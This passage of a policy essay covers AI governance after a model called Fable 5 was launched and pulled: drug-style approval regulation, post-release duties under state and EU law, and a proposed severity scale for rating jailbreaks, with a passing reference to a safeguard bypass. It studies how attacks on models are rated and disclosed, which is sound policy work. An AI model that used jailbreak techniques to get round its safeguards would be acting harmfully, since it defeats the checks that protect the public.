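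Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, relies partly on this kind of reasoning. It warns that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the new version, if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report. If Anthropic clearly leads in building a model that can automate AI research, it also promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Fable 5's launch shows that a much smaller lead matters too, because Anthropic expected rivals to need six to twelve months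 to catch up.

### Whether AI models should need approval like drugs

People were proposing drug-style approval for AI well before Fable 5. Under approval regulation, a company can't sell its product until a public agency has examined the evidence and approved the sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI needed this because AI companies had already broken voluntary commitments.

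The AI Now Institute, a US research group, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to consider what the FDA's experience could teach. The institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that after-the-fact enforcement leaves the hardest work to under-resourced groups and often comes too late to repair the damage. Requiring approval in advance instead makes the manufacturer prove its case. In June, the government had to find a reason to take Fable 5 offline, whereas under an approval system Anthropic would have had to give the government a reason to allow the launch.

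AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that AI policy has focused on risk and paid too little attention to whether products work. The FDA judges safety and effectiveness together because a dangerous drug may be worth taking if it cures something. Developers who release early behind broad filters rely on the same comparison when they argue that access to everything the filters don't block is worth the remaining risk. They publish many capability test scores, but these don't measure how much users gain from having the model two months sooner. A drug company with so little evidence of benefit to patients would struggle to get even provisional approval.

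Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it. The product is hard to define. Regulators don't know what all the harms might be, let alone how likely they are. The risks can spread from one user or system to others, and many companies are involved in building and using a model.

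Some of these objections are stronger than others when applied to the release of a hosted model. The product is hard to define if thousands of companies can download a model and alter it. It is easier to define with Fable 5, which Anthropic runs behind its own classifiers on servers it controls or rents. A regulator could approve the model, classifiers and hosting together. Not knowing the harms is a bigger problem, because a red team can test only for misuse that somebody has thought of, whereas a drug trial has a list of outcomes to measure.

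*Certified Safe* (2024) accepts that an agency would face serious challenges but still calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation. It presents some of its recommendations as urgent groundwork and others as steps for governments to pursue before applying approval regulation to frontier models. This is a reasonable answer to Carpenter and Ezell, who expected better testing methods and experience with other rules to make approval more workable. But it also means approval would come later, and developers are already releasing dangerous models.

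Other proposals would involve the regulator earlier. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests adapting the FDA's stages, from laboratory research to monitoring after sale, so that regulators deal with a developer throughout and fewer unexpected risks emerge after approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require companies to report large training runs to the government. The requirements could later expand to include a risk assessment and perhaps, eventually, approval before training starts. Neither proposal would determine how broad a filter should be, because developers learn what a model can do and which requests are dangerous mainly by testing the finished model.

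A practical objection to all of these plans is that reviews could take too long. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug in ten months, or six for a priority application. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months. If each had needed a six-month review, a regulator would still have been reviewing Fable 5 when Fable 5.2 was ready. The regulator could instead approve a developer's safeguards and its plan for changing them, then review each new model only where it goes beyond the plan.

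More fundamentally, approval in advance does little for a safeguard that the developer promises to revise afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the FDA highly for its oversight of AI medical devices, partly because the agency can order recalls, but finds its monitoring after authorisation weaker than its review beforehand, with much of the monitoring left to manufacturers' own reports. The delays in confirmatory trials also suggest that oversight weakens after approval. If governments copied only the FDA's approval process, they would neglect the oversight after release, which matters more for a model like Fable 5.

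More recent proposals borrow from other industries. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US plan from November, is modeled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Government agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months and set the safeguards for each level. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Their access would address the developer's control of the data, since they could check a claim about miss rates without the company publishing anything an attacker could use.

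Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could probably agree on tests faster than a new agency. But drug companies have finished trials years late even with a regulator overseeing them, so an industry body would need some way to penalise its members.

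### What developers must do after a release

A duty to follow up on a safeguard needs a deadline, a measure of success and a consequence for failure. Anthropic's policy partly meets these requirements. The company promises to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards. It promises to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

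These promises set a minimum level of protection and no maximum. Anthropic could block all biology indefinitely without breaking them. The minimum is also vague, because the policy attaches no miss rate to "at least as robust". An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't judge the results. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy with its board's approval, and issued five new versions between February and July 2026.

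Other developers' promises have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

Several laws now give these frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least yearly. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

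The European Union has the strongest penalties. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and impose large fines. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for monitoring after release. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework based mainly on that code. Under the template, developers report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity, and reassess the framework at least once a year or after a material change.

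| Source of the duty | Deadlines | Measure | Consequence or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every 3–6 months | At least as robust as its first classifiers | Yearly outside review of procedure |
| California | Incident report in 15 days; framework review every year | The developer's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident report in 72 hours | The developer's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
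| Illinois, from 2027 | Audit every year from 2028 | The developer's own framework | Independent auditor |
| European Union | Incident reports by severity; reassessment at least yearly | The developer's risk assessment, which the Commission can test | Fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |

These deadlines are all for reporting, reviewing or auditing, and none requires a developer to change a safeguard by a set date. The state laws depend heavily on what the developer's framework says, so a promise in a launch post to narrow a filter "as soon as possible" gives a regulator little to enforce. The California law could still be useful if a developer chose to bind itself. For example, if Anthropic's framework promised to publish miss rates before and after every change to a classifier, failing to do so could bring a fine. Auditors in Illinois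 could examine claims such as Anthropic's in August that its narrower biology filter still triggered on dangerous research.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because developers would need permission before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three concentrate on stopping dangerous models, and the comparison mentions no timetable for narrowing a safeguard that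 blocks too much.

Existing law also gives developers more reason to stop attacks than to avoid blocking legitimate users. If an attack gets through, the developer may have to report it within days, but it would not have to report blocking every virologist in the country. By contrast, when the FDA imposes a REMS, it must avoid unduly burdening patients' access to the drug. For AI, the pressure to narrow a filter comes almost entirely from customers, and virologists are a small market.

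### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks could provide part of what these laws lack, at least for tightening a safeguard. Anthropic proposed it on 30 June, as Fable 5 was about to return, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
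- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

In a fuller draft in July, Anthropic named it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Testers score a jailbreak on each criterion and add the scores to find its level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, testers stop scoring and assign the jailbreak level 0, however easy it is to use.

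Adding the scores can hide important differences. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else, while another scores 1 on all four criteria. Both total 4 and start at the same level, although the first gives an expert a dangerous new ability and the second gives many people a little help. To address this, Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

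The Amazon bypass would probably have been rated level 0 on the scale, since Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Officials who feared what someone might find next could have argued for a higher level, but they would have had to give a reason, which alone would have been an improvement on the events of June. The scale would not have settled who decides when a developer and a government disagree about the score.

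Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. Organisations use those ratings to set repair deadlines. In 2019, for example, the US government told its civilian agencies to repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Anthropic promises an immediate fix only for the most severe jailbreaks, and its July draft sets no repair times for lower severity levels.

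The scale also depends on people reporting what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praised Anthropic for letting anyone submit a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and for letting researchers warn other developers who might have the same problem. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

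By November, the proposal had moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had put forward a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Wider adoption would make it harder for one company to define its own failures as minor, though developers would still write the scale for judging their own products.

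Anthropic's draft also contains the start of a rule for relaxing safeguards. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. By the same logic, a developer could regularly check which blocked tasks other available tools can now do and stop blocking those. Anthropic did something like this in September when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which the older Opus 5 did about as well. But the comparison includes rivals' models, so one company's careless release would give all the others a reason to loosen their filters.
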